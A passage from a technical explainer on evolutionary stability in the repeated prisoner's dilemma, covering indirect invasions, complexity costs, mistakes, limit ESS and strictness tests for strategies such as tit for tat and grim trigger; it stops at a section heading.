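Players could also randomise, either by choosing a plan at random before the first round or by choosing individual actions at random during play. As in a game played once, neither can produce a strict equilibrium. Suppose every player tosses a coin before the game to decide between tit for tat and always cooperate. Everyone earns 20, and so does a mutant that always plays tit for tat.

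A mixed strategy can still be an ESS, as the hawk-dove game shows, so the repeated game requires a separate argument. Suppose residents mix three pure strategies, so each resident meets at most three kinds of partner. A partner's first two moves could follow four possible sequences (cooperate twice, defect twice, or do one of each in either order), so at least one sequence never occurs. A mutant can use the same mixture but change what one of its strategies does after the missing sequence. It then earns the same as the residents in every pairing. With more strategies in the mixture, there is still a missing sequence within a few more rounds, because the number of possible sequences doubles each round. Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended the instability result to finite mixtures in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989).

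This argument fails if residents both cooperate and defect with positive probability after every history, because every history can then occur. But if such a strategy is a best reply to itself, cooperating and defecting must earn the same after every history, since otherwise a player would do better to drop the worse action. Every strategy therefore earns the same against the residents, so they can resist invasion only if they satisfy condition 2 against every other strategy.

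When δ = 0.9 and the mutant plays tit for tat, it earns 20 against another mutant. A resident will sometimes defect against a mutant, and any defection against tit for tat loses more than it gains. The resident therefore averages less than 20 against the mutant, and condition 2 fails.

These two arguments together cover every strategy. If a strategy rules out one of the two actions after some history that occurs, its players never see a partner take that action there, so a mutant can respond to it differently without affecting any payoff. All other strategies play both actions with positive probability after every history, and tit for tat defeats them.

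Brembs reports that Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended the published proof to randomising strategies in 1994. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) describes the finding that no ESS exists as the result of a series of papers over fifteen years, and limits the claim to players who maintain long-term relationships.

### Games in which strict equilibria do exist

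These results assume that players may use any strategy, that they make no mistakes and that only payoffs matter. Changing any one of these assumptions can remove the ties. For example, Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake.

Another possibility is to break ties by complexity. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) studies players who choose machines like the ones drawn earlier for tit for tat. They care about payoffs first, but if two machines earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states. Always defect is then the only ESS. Its neutral mutants, such as suspicious tit for tat, need at least two states, so players now prefer always defect to them. Tit for tat is not an ESS, because always cooperate earns the same 20 with one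 state instead of two. Always cooperate is not stable either, since defectors can exploit it.

Strict equilibria with cooperation exist in a model of repeated play with restarts. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) let each player choose a fixed sequence of m actions, the last of which repeats indefinitely. Two partners continue along their sequences as long as they take the same action, and both go back to the beginning whenever their actions differ.

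A player's sequence contains no instructions for situations that never arise. Two players with the same sequence carry out every action in it, and two players with different sequences eventually act differently in a round they actually play. With m = 2, the payoffs used here and a weight of 0.9 on each following round, the four possible sequences compare as follows:

| Sequence that everyone plays | Resident's payoff | Best payoff from a different sequence |
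|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 20 | 30 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 2 | 30 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 18 | 14.2 |
| Defect, then defect | 0 | −4.7 |

The last two sequences are strict equilibria, and one of them leads to lasting cooperation after an opening defection. Russell and colleagues call such an opening a hazing period. A player who defects in the second round gains 1 but then has to restart with the opening defection, earning 0 instead of 2 in the following round. That loss is worth 1.8 at the time of the defection. If everyone cooperates from the start, a defector loses nothing by restarting and can collect 3 in every round.

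The required length of the hazing depends on the payoffs. Russell and colleagues find that, for very patient players, a stable sequence must begin with at least (T − R)/(R − P) + 1 defections, rounded down to a whole number. One defection is enough with the payoffs used here, but two are needed with Axelrod's, so no cooperative sequence of length two is stable under his payoffs.

Russell and colleagues prove that a strict equilibrium in this model is exponentially stable under the replicator dynamics, meaning that small disturbances die out exponentially. They also find that longer hazing periods attract the population from a wider range of starting mixtures, even though everyone earns less. Sequences of length three show why this is plausible. With one opening defection, residents earn 18 and the best alternative earns 15.6. With two, residents earn 16.2 and the best alternative earns only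 9.0, so departing from the sequence lowers a player's payoff by about three times as much.

Strictness is possible here because the restart rule automatically punishes every mismatch. If players could choose how to respond to a mismatch, their strategies would again include plans for situations that never arise among residents, and strategies that differed only in those plans would tie.

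## What happens when neutral mutants can spread?

A population can lose a neutrally stable strategy even though no single mutant earns more than the residents. Neutral mutants can become common by chance, and they may then allow another strategy to spread that could not have invaded the original population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every equilibrium is vulnerable to this kind of indirect invasion if players are likely enough to meet again.

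### Many neutrally stable strategies

According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bendor and Swistak showed in 1995 that the game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies. They range from full defection to full cooperation, so neutral stability alone predicts very little.

Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, compare strategies by the share of the population each needs to stabilise. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share. The less a strategy earns against copies of itself, the larger the share it needs, and pure defection needs the largest. The barriers calculated earlier fit this ranking. Tit for tat needs just over 1/18 of the population to hold out against defectors, while defectors need more than 17/18 to hold out against tit for tat.

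This ranking supports Robert Axelrod's intuition that retaliating cooperators have an advantage. But it measures resistance to many newcomers arriving at once, whereas a neutral mutant can start as one individual and spread without selection favoring it.

### From tit for tat to always defect

Suppose always cooperate appears in a population of tit for tat. Everyone still earns 20, so its share q changes only by chance. A constant defector who enters this mixture earns 3 against tit for tat and 30 against always cooperate, or on average

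3(1 − q) + 30q = 3 + 27q.

Once q is above 17/27, or about 63 per cent, defectors earn more than 20, which is more than either of the other strategies earns. They could not have invaded tit for tat alone. In an indirect invasion like this one, a neutral mutant spreads by chance and allows a second mutant to invade.

Defectors can enter once unconditional cooperators make up 63 per cent of the population, but they don't necessarily take over. An unconditional cooperator loses 10 when it meets a defector, while a tit-for-tat player loses only 1, so the invasion removes mostly unconditional cooperators. Under the replicator dynamics with these three strategies, tit for tat grows whenever defectors are present and its own share is above 1/18. If a few defectors enter a population with 30 per cent tit for tat and 70 per cent always cooperate, they grow to about 4 per cent and then die out, leaving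 tit for tat at about 46 per cent. A few defectors can take over only if always cooperate has first drifted above 17/18, or about 94 per cent. In a finite population, defectors can also take over by chance.

*Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) defines a strategy as robust if no series of neutral mutants can give another mutant a selective advantage. In a single round of the donation game, left-handed defection is robust because drifting to right-handed defection gives no other mutant an advantage. Tit for tat is not robust in the repeated game. Robustness is weaker than evolutionary stability and stronger than neutral stability. A population playing a robust strategy may drift, but only within a set of strategies that is stable as a whole.

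### From always defect to cooperation

Drift can also lead out of defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example that starts with always defect and its neutral mutant, suspicious tit for tat. The second mutant, cooperate-tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. At δ = 0.9, the row player earns:

| | Against always defect | Against suspicious tit for tat | Against cooperate-tit-for-tat |
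|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Cooperate-tit-for-tat | −1.9 | 17 | 20 |

If suspicious players make up a share q, the second mutant earns 17q − 1.9(1 − q), which is positive once q is above about 10 per cent. This requires far less drift than the way down. The invasion also reinforces itself, because suspicious players earn 21 against the newcomers and constant defectors earn only 5.7. Selection then removes the defectors, and the population approaches a mixture of seventeen cooperate-tit-for-tat players to every suspicious player, in which everyone earns about 19.8.

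These two paths make defection look easier to leave than cooperation. But other mutants create other paths, and how often a population takes each path depends on how often the necessary mutants appear.

### A path out of every equilibrium

*Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* (van Veelen, 2007) shows that no strategy is robust against indirect invasions when the continuation probability is high enough. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that in repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict, there is always a neutral mutant that can drift into an equilibrium population and give a second mutant a selective advantage. This result extends to finite mixtures of strategies.

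To build a path towards less cooperation, start with any pure equilibrium in which residents sometimes cooperate:

1. Choose a neutral mutant that follows the residents' usual sequence of actions whatever its partner does. Among residents it behaves normally, but it never retaliates.
2. Let this mutant become common by chance.
3. Introduce always defect. It earns 3 in every round in which the mutants cooperate, where they earn 2 with each other, and it loses nothing in the other rounds.

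A path towards more cooperation needs a mutant that rewards cooperation instead of one that fails to punish defection. This mutant acts like the residents until its partner cooperates in a round in which residents would defect. It then rewards the partner with later cooperation worth more than the 1 point the partner lost by cooperating. Once this mutant is common, a second mutant can profit by cooperating in that round. This requires a continuation probability high enough for later rounds to make up for the loss.

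Unlike the third strategy in Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem, neither mutant here needs to be constantly replenished, because the first spreads by chance and selection favours the second.

### Simulated populations

A path may exist but be reached too rarely to matter. *In and Out of Equilibrium* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2010) reports simulations in which populations do reach such paths through ordinary mutation.

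*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the method in detail. Each individual plays a machine like those drawn earlier for tit for tat, with no limit on the number of states. In every generation, individuals meet in random pairs and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Each offspring mutates with probability 0.0001. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the action in a state or redirects an arrow. Repeated mutations can eventually turn any machine into any other. The payoffs are the ones used here with 1 added to each, and δ is 0.75, so a repeated game lasts four rounds on average.

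García and van Veelen describe a population by the most common strategies that together make up at least 90 per cent of it, so that mutants that keep appearing and failing are not mistaken for real change. They treat machines that always behave identically as one strategy. They use a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible reply to a machine and so check whether the machine is in equilibrium with itself.

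Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria but did not stay at any one of them. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. Larger populations follow selection more closely, so they rarely leave an equilibrium against selection, but they can still leave when neutral mutants spread by drift.

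García and van Veelen conclude that greater intelligence would not end the cycles, because the theorem already allows every possible deterministic strategy. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise. Van Veelen and García still expect populations to be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average.

### Charging for complexity

One proposed fix is to penalize complicated strategies slightly. Volij used complexity only to break ties in payoff, whereas *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) subtracts a penalty k from a machine's average payoff per round for each of its states. As in Volij's model, tit for tat then does worse than always cooperate instead of tying with it, because always cooperate needs one fewer state.

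Always defect becomes a strict Nash equilibrium because all its neutral mutants need more states. Van Veelen and García show that always defect also has a single positive invasion barrier that holds against all mutants.

Cooperative machines can't keep a punishment state that they never use, because a mutant could drop it and save k, the cost of a state. They can therefore punish a partner only by returning to a state that residents also pass through. Van Veelen and García prove that every neutrally stable machine must therefore defect in the first round. One such machine defects once, cooperates until its partner defects, and then returns to its first state. It earns 18 at δ = 0.9, before subtracting the cost of its two states, and is neutrally stable if k is small enough.

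A cost per state breaks ties between machines of different sizes, but a mutant can still tie with the residents by redirecting a transition without adding a state. For example, a mutant that ignores defections after the opening round and keeps cooperating has the same cost and earns the same as the residents. A constant defector earns 14.2 against the residents and 27 against the mutant, so it earns more than 18 on average once the mutant's share passes about 30 per cent.

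Earlier models gave different results because they ranked payoffs and complexity differently. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) and Volij both model endless games in which only the average payoff per round counts. In a population of defectors, a tit for tat mutant then does as well as always defect, since losing 1 point once does not change an endless average. Binmore and Samuelson next compare how the two strategies do against tit for tat, and consider complexity last. Tit for tat cooperates with itself, so it displaces always defect, and every stable machine eventually cooperates with copies of itself. Volij considers complexity before payoffs against the mutant, so only always defect is stable. David Cooper (1996) instead subtracted a fixed amount from the payoff for each state, as van Veelen and García do, and found neutrally stable strategies at every level of cooperation when that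 amount is low enough. With δ below 1, van Veelen and García find that some levels are no longer possible.

Schlag also deducts payoff for each state a strategy uses, and studies the replicator dynamics. Permanent defection is the only pure strategy that belongs to an asymptotically stable set. If certain strategies must be present at the start, a second pure strategy, "Tat for Tit", which also opens with a defection, can belong to such a set when players are very patient and the deduction is tiny.

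How much always defect benefits in practice depends on the size of the cost, k. At δ = 0.9, its invasion barrier stays at 1/18 or more however small k becomes. But when k is small, suspicious tit for tat has only a tiny disadvantage and can still become common by chance. Van Veelen and García call such mutants "almost neutral". In their simulations, cooperation rises as k falls and approaches the level reached without any cost. For a fixed k, larger populations cooperate less, because selection acts more reliably against the small disadvantage and defection becomes harder to leave.

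### Populations that cooperate almost all the time

Large populations have the opposite effect in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026). In its model, a strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last one or two rounds. Each generation, individuals play randomly chosen partners. Each individual then either adopts a new random strategy or compares payoffs with another individual, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if it earned more.

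With 1,000 individuals, a mutation rate of 1 per cent and memory of two rounds, the population reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games Nowak tested. In some of these games, players earn most by taking turns to defect, and the population evolved to do so. For the prisoner's dilemma, memory of one round was enough.

Nowak also tested donation games in which the cost was much higher relative to the benefit than in the running example, where it is a third. When the cost was about 95 per cent of the benefit and players remembered two rounds, the median cooperation rate was 54 per cent in populations of 100 and 97 per cent in populations of 1,000. Under the most favourable settings tested, cooperation remained high at costs of up to 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

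These results don't refute the theorem about indirect invasions. Nowak accepts that cooperation is never fully stable, and finds that it usually ends when reciprocators drift towards excessive leniency. The populations simply spend much more time cooperating than defecting. The two sets of simulations differ in several ways:

| | *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* | Nowak, standard settings |
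|---|---|---|
| Memory | machines of any size | last one or two rounds |
| Mistakes | none | at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of either action |
| Length of the game | 4 rounds on average | endless |
| New mutants per generation | about 0.05 to 0.1 | about 10 |
| Kind of mutation | a small change to the parent's machine | an entirely new strategy, often with extreme probabilities |

Nowak's own tests point most clearly to mutation. When mutants are rare, a defecting population of 1,000 takes about 80,000 generations to escape defection. At a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent, it takes a few hundred. These figures are for memory of one round and a cost of 95 per cent. In the same setting, moderate mutation makes spells of cooperation about 2.5 times as long as when mutation is very rare. In populations of 100, mutation only shortens them. This may be why *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct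 reciprocity*, which simulated populations of 100 to 200, found a weaker benefit.

Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold many different strategies, and this diversity slows the drift to always cooperate. The running example suggests that a few defectors can have this effect. If 1 per cent of the population always defects, tit for tat earns 0.09 more on average than always cooperate, so selection now acts against always cooperate. Suspicious tit-for-tat players have the opposite effect, so the benefit depends on which mutants keep arriving. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* likewise finds that, in games of fixed length, the direct effect of mutants usually helps constant defectors most.

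The outcome also depends on the kind of mutation. When Nowak drew every probability uniformly, without favouring values near 0 and 1, payoffs in many games stayed below the maximum. García and Traulsen, whom Nowak cites, found less cooperation when mutants could differ from their parents only in limited ways. García and van Veelen's mutations, which make small changes to machines, are similarly limited.

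Longer memory alone cannot explain the difference, since García and van Veelen's machines can have memories far longer than two rounds. A short memory may even help by leaving fewer hidden plans in which strategies can differ. The game doesn't need to be infinite either. Nowak found much the same results for memory of one round when games lasted 1,000 rounds on average, though that is still far more than four.

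The contribution of mistakes is harder to isolate. Nowak varied how often they occurred and found that cooperation suffered in some games when the rate approached 1 per cent, but never tested a rate of zero. Even very rare mistakes produce histories that would otherwise never occur, and in those histories tit for tat and always cooperate behave differently.

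## Why do mistakes make strictness after every history matter?

If players sometimes take an action they did not intend, every history is possible. A mutant will then sometimes reach a history where its plan differs from the residents' plan, and what happens there affects its average payoff. A strategy that is the only best reply to itself after every history is then a strict equilibrium of the whole repeated game, and therefore an ESS.

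### How mistakes break ties

Suppose that in every round each player intends one of two actions but takes the other by mistake 1 per cent of the time. Both players see the actions taken. A strategy now specifies which action to intend, and mutants make mistakes as often as residents.

Any of the 21 possible histories in the first three rounds can now occur, not just the three on the path. If a history contains k mistakes over n rounds, two residents reach it with probability 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For example, a tit-for-tat player has a just under 1 per cent chance of being the only one to cooperate in the first round. Histories that follow a player's own mistakes also occur, so plans for them now affect payoffs.

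Mistakes can also break ties in a mutant's favour. With mistakes, residents in a population of tit for tat earn 18.3 on average, while a mutant that always cooperates earns 19.5. The mutant does better because it never retaliates against a mistaken defection, whereas two residents keep retaliating against each other for many rounds.

Robert Boyd's result about mistakes therefore depends on a condition that guarantees the residents win. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, he requires the strategy to be a "strong perfect equilibrium" against itself, meaning that it is the strict best response to itself after every possible sequence of behaviour. Boyd found that always defect and a modified version of tit for tat both have this property.

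### Adding up a mutant's losses

Let x be the resident strategy and y any mutant. Follow a mutant that plays against a resident until it reaches a history h where, for the first time, y prescribes a different action from x. Until then the mutant has behaved as a resident would, mistakes included, so it reaches h with the same probability as a resident. Write π(h) for that probability, n for the number of rounds before h, and ℓ(h) for how much less a player earns from h onwards by following y instead of x. Then

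u(x, x) − u(y, x) = Σ δⁿ π(h) ℓ(h),

where the sum covers every history at which y first departs from x. The factor δⁿ is the chance that the game lasts long enough to get there. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove this formula as a lemma.

Boyd's result follows. Any mutant strategy departs from the resident strategy after at least one history, so the sum has at least one term. Mistakes make every π(h) positive, and strictness after every history makes every ℓ(h) positive. The mutant therefore earns less than the residents.

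Suspicious tit for tat ties with always defect when nobody makes mistakes. With mistakes, it first departs from always defect after its partner has cooperated by accident, because it then intends to cooperate in return. This raises its chance of cooperating in that round from 1 to 99 per cent and costs it 0.98. It will respond to later accidents in the same way, which costs another 0.09 on average, so ℓ(h) is about 1.07. At δ = 0.9, the losses add up as follows:

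| Round of first departure | Chance of departing in that round | Weight δⁿ | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0096 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.81 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0098 | 0.73 | 0.0076 |
| 5 or later | | | 0.0624 |
| Total | | | 0.0882 |

The mutants' small loss against residents, L = 0.088, still gives the residents some protection, because mutants also gain little from each other when they cooperate only after a mistake. Against another mutant, a mutant earns G = 1.23 more than a resident would, so the invasion barrier is 6.7 per cent. As mistakes become rarer, L and G shrink in proportion and the barrier approaches 1/18, the same barrier that always defect has against tit for tat.

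### Checking one departure at a time

Verifying strictness directly requires comparing x with infinitely many alternative plans after infinitely many histories. The one-step deviation principle makes this much easier. A one-step deviation takes a different action once and then returns to the strategy. If no one-step deviation raises a player's payoff after any history, no other plan does either.

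To see why, take a plan that departs from x only during the next few rounds. Each departure in the last of those rounds is a one-step deviation, so undoing it cannot lower the player's payoff. The player can then undo the departures in the round before, and so on back to x. The plan therefore cannot earn more than x. A plan that departs forever cannot earn more either. At δ = 0.9, all payoffs more than 100 rounds away are together worth about a thousandth of a point at most. If an endless plan gained anything, following it for enough rounds and then returning to x would also gain, which the first argument rules out.

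If every one-step deviation strictly lowers the payoff, so does every other deviation. After taking a different action at h, a mutant can do no better than return to x, so its loss ℓ(h) is at least the loss from the one-step deviation at h.

A strategy with finitely many states requires only finitely many checks. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes such a test, based on a proof by Robert Sugden. The test starts from any combination of the two players' states. The resident's next action is known, so a mutant has two options, each leading to a known combination. Every path eventually returns to a combination it has already visited, so its total payoff is easy to calculate. If following the resident strategy gives a strictly higher payoff than any alternative from every starting combination, the strategy is evolutionarily stable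 when mistakes are rare enough.

A strategy is subgame perfect if it is a best reply to itself after every history, even if other replies do equally well. Dal Bó and Pujals call the strategy "strict subgame perfect" if this older condition holds without ties. Generous tit for tat illustrates the difference. It cooperates after the partner cooperates, and with some probability after the partner defects. Suppose that probability is 17/27, with δ = 0.9 and mistakes too rare to affect the sums. A player who defects gains 1 immediately but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 10/27. This reduces the player's expected discounted payoff by 0.9 × 3 × 10/27 = 1, so cooperating and defecting tie after every history.

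Generous tit for tat is then subgame perfect but not strict after any history, and it is easy to invade. Constant defectors earn 20 against it, as much as residents do, and 0 against each other, while a resident loses 6.7 against a defector. Boerlijst and colleagues study such strategies in endless games and call a strategy an equalizer if every opponent earns the same against it. When both players use equalizers, neither can gain or lose by switching.

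### When the players' pasts differ

Strictness at every history is sufficient for stability. Whether it is also necessary depends on whether the two players have the same past.

Suppose one player defected in the first round and the other cooperated. The victim's history is "I cooperated, my partner defected", and the defector's is the reverse. Suppose also that the resident strategy x is not strict at the victim's history, so the victim could choose the other action and earn just as much. Let y be a mutant that chooses the other action at the victim's history and follows x everywhere else.

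Against residents, y earns the same as x. When two mutants meet and one becomes a victim, its partner has the defector's history, after which y and x agree. Two mutants therefore never depart from x at the same time. The same thing happens in Selten's theorem about owners and intruders, except that there the players have different roles rather than different pasts. Condition 2 fails, so x is not an ESS.

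An ESS must therefore be strict at every history that mistakes can produce and in which the two players have different pasts. This rules out generous tit for tat whenever its probability of forgiving is strictly between 0 and 1. A player whose partner has defected is willing to randomise only if forgiving and retaliating earn the same payoff. A mutant that always forgives at one such history then earns as much as the residents do, against both residents and other mutants.

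### When the players' pasts are the same

Two players have identical histories before the first round and for as long as their actions have matched in every round. If two mutants deviate from the resident strategy at such a history, they do so at the same time. They may then do worse against each other than residents do against them, which breaks the tie in the residents' favour, as in the hawk-dove game without roles.

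One can use this to build a stable strategy that randomises in the repeated donation game. In the first round, each player cooperates with probability 17/18. If both defect, they defect for good. After any other first round, they start playing win-stay lose-shift, beginning with cooperation. With rare mistakes and δ = 0.9, the first move then determines a player's total payoff:

| | Partner cooperates first | Partner defects first |
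|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates first | 20 | 17 |
| Player defects first | 21 | 0 |

A player who defects alone gains 1, but if the partner also defects, both lose all later cooperation. The partner cooperates first with probability 17/18, so cooperating and defecting on the first move both earn 19.8, and neither is a strict best reply. If a mutant cooperates first with a different probability r, another mutant earns 18(r − 17/18)² less against it than a resident does, so Condition 2 holds for every such mutant.

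A mutant that departs later earns strictly less, because both continuations are strict at every history. Permanent defection is strict because cooperating loses a point and gains nothing in return. By the test of Boerlijst and colleagues, win-stay lose-shift is strict when T + δP is less than R + δR, and here the two sums are 3 and 3.8. So an ESS can include a random choice at a history the players share, even though it must be strict wherever their pasts differ.

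### When mistakes become ever rarer

Six years before Boyd's paper, Selten's *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983) used mistakes to define a limit ESS for games with more than one stage. Selten considered a sequence of versions of a game in which players' mistakes become less and less likely. If each version has an ESS and those ESSs approach some strategy, that strategy is a limit ESS of the original game. He had used rare mistakes in 1975 to narrow down the set of equilibria, but here they admit strategies that fail the ordinary ESS test.

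In a 1990 paper, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin treated mistakes as infinitely rare. Bernergård (2010) explains in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* that they first compare two strategies' payoffs without mistakes. If the payoffs are equal, they compare them given one mistake, then two, and so on. So a mutant that differs from the residents only after three mistakes can still lose to them, although its disadvantage would take a very long time to show in a real population.

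Leimar (1997), in *Repeated Games*, applied Selten's concept to strategies based on states and found many pure limit ESSs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mistakes therefore restore stability but don't determine which strategy a population will adopt. Leimar also concluded that randomised limit ESSs are possible, but that nobody had found one. The strategy above with the random first move is an example, because it remains stable as mistakes become rarer, with a slight adjustment to its probability.

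Van Damme (1991), in *Stability and Perfection of Nash Equilibria*, reports a result by Larry Samuelson that fits the argument about different pasts. If opponents in a contest always have different roles, a limit ESS must be pure, and no other strategy can be equivalent to it in payoffs.

A limit ESS can be much less stable than its name suggests. Heller (2014), in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games*, gives an example with a single round and three options:

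| | Against first option | Against second option | Against third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second option | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose residents intend to play the first option but play each of the other two by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The first option then earns 2.01 against them, and the second earns 2.00. The first still earns more however rare the mistakes become, so it is a limit ESS. Without mistakes, the two options earn the same against residents, but mutants playing the second earn 3 against each other, while a resident earns 1 against a mutant, so the first option is not even neutrally stable.

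With mistakes, the first option has an invasion barrier of only about 0.5 per cent, and the barrier shrinks as mistakes become rarer. Heller attributes this problem to Selten's definition, which implicitly assumes that mutants are rare even compared with mistakes. He proposes the uniform limit ESS instead, which requires a single barrier that holds throughout the sequence of games. Every uniform limit ESS is neutrally stable. Heller also reports that the limit ESSs in existing applications, including Leimar's, meet this stronger requirement.

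### One barrier against every mutant

Even a strict equilibrium may lack a single barrier that holds against all mutants, because some mutants may lose almost nothing. For example, a mutant that departs from always defect only after ten mistakes loses far less than 0.09.

If the resident strategy is pure and has finitely many states, however, the two players' states can form only finitely many combinations, so there are only finitely many one-step losses. If all of them are positive, so is the smallest, m. To derive a barrier from m, let D be the sum of δⁿπ(h) over the histories where the mutant first departs. D measures how likely the mutant is to depart, with later departures counting for less.

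1. Each departure costs the mutant at least m against a resident, so L is at least mD.
2. Two mutants behave like residents until one of them departs. The chance that either departs is at most twice the chance that a given one does, so it contributes at most 2D.
3. After a departure, payoffs can differ by at most 4 per round, the distance between −1 and 3. At δ = 0.9 that makes 40 in total, so G is at most 80D.
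4. The barrier L/(L + G) is therefore at least m/(m + 80). D has cancelled out.

For always defect, m is close to 1 when mistakes are rare, so no single mutant can invade with less than about 1.2 per cent of the population. This figure is cautious, well below the 6.7 per cent for suspicious tit for tat. It does not shrink as mistakes become rarer, so always defect is also a uniform limit ESS. Fudenberg and Maskin similarly rely on finiteness. Bernergård notes that their proof starts from the history after which a strategy earns least, and that this history exists because the strategy has finite complexity.

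With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest loss from deviating. For example, a cooperative strategy could count the rounds and punish a lone defection in round n with just enough mutual defection that the defector loses 1/n. If both players defect in the same round, it carries on as if neither had. Every departure from this strategy brings some loss. A mutant that defects only in round n loses 1/n against a resident, measured from that round. Against another mutant, it avoids the punishment and earns 2 + 1/n more than a resident would. The barrier is therefore 1/(2n + 2), which is 5 per cent for n = 9 and 0.5 per cent for n = 99. The strategy can resist each of these mutants if the mutant is rare enough, but no single barrier works for all of them.

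The size of the barrier also depends on the continuation probability δ. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, considers a strategy that alternates between cooperation and defection and, once anyone breaks the pattern, defects forever. At δ = 0.9 it is strict at every history when mistakes are rare. A mutant could instead cooperate once after a break, then keep cooperating only if its partner had also cooperated. After a break, this mutant earns 1 less than a resident would against a resident, but 17 more than a resident would against another mutant, so the barrier is 1/18. At δ = 0.99 the barrier falls to 1/198.

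In his example, Maskin assumes that players care only about their average payoff over an endless game. Losing a single round then doesn't change a player's payoff, so the mutant ties with the residents and can invade from any starting share. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that an endless game of this kind has no ESS, since two strategies that differ only in their first three hundred moves earn the same average. Mistakes cannot break that tie. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) model endless games with mistakes in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*. They look for Nash equilibria because evolutionary stability is generally unattainable.

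### When some histories stay out of reach

Boyd's argument works only if mistakes can lead to every history. In practice, mistakes may go in only one direction. Someone who intends to help may forget or lack the means, while someone who intends not to help is unlikely to help by accident. Suppose, then, that players sometimes defect when they intend to cooperate, but never the reverse.

In a population of always defect, nobody now cooperates, even by mistake. Suspicious tit for tat therefore never encounters cooperation it would copy, so it ties with always defect again. Always defect is still the only best reply after every history, but some of those histories have probability zero and so contribute nothing to the formula for a mutant's loss.

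When players can defect by mistake but never cooperate by mistake, no pure strategy is an ESS. If residents intend to defect after some history that occurs, nobody cooperates there, so a mutant can plan a different response to such cooperation without affecting any payoff. If residents intend to cooperate after every history that occurs, constant defectors can exploit them.

Selten's definition allows this case because it lets the minimum probability of an action be zero. Heller describes a stricter version of the limit ESS from his earlier work. In that version, every action has some chance of occurring by mistake, and the strategy must remain stable whatever the relative frequencies of the mistakes.

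## Which strategies are strict in every state?

If mistakes are very rare, always defect is strict in every state at any continuation probability. Grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and a modified tit for tat are also strict in every state if another round is likely enough. Tit for tat itself is never strict in every state, because the condition that makes its cooperation worthwhile also makes cooperating better than retaliating when it is supposed to retaliate.

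### A short list of comparisons

One-step deviations can be checked by hand when a strategy has few states. If the strategy has two states, for example, two residents can be in at most four combinations of states. In each combination, the prescribed action must earn more than the other action, counting the payoff in this round plus δ times the total for the combination that follows.

If further mistakes are rare enough, we can leave them out of the sums. A tiny chance of a mistake changes each sum only slightly, so it cannot reverse any of a finite number of strict inequalities. A strategy that satisfies all these inequalities is therefore an ESS.

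Leimar built a general theory of state-based strategies. It connects to the study of animal behaviour, where researchers describe an animal's internal state by motivational variables. An animal that becomes more aggressive after an attack and calms down later can follow a state-based strategy without remembering the whole history.

The theory also covers players with different roles. In Leimar's model of social dominance, a dominant animal can punish a subordinate in a dispute over a resource. Under some stable strategies, the dominant animal can use punishment to control who gets the resource, but under others it cannot.

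Leimar also studied a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move alternately, and found several limit ESSs. One closely matches reciprocal altruism as the biologist Robert Trivers described it. Memory matters more when players alternate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) considers players who remember only one round and sometimes make mistakes. Every stable cooperative strategy must then randomise after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable. Leimar's states can carry information from earlier rounds too.

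### Always defect and grim trigger

Always defect has a single state, and cooperating once lowers a player's payoff by P − S = 1 for any δ, because the partner goes on defecting.

Grim trigger, as described so far, reacts only to the partner's defections, and this version is not strict in every state. If a player defects by mistake, the partner will defect for good, but the player's own machine is still in its cooperative state. It prescribes cooperation in the next round, which loses the player 1 point and achieves nothing. Counting the player's own defections too fixes this. Boerlijst and colleagues use such a version, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round.

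This version has two situations to check. During punishment, cooperating costs P − S = 1, as it does with always defect. During cooperation, a player who defects gets T once and P from then on, so the strategy is strict if

R/(1 − δ) > T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ > (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/3.

At δ = 0.9, the two sides of the first inequality are 20 and 3.

### Why tit for tat fails

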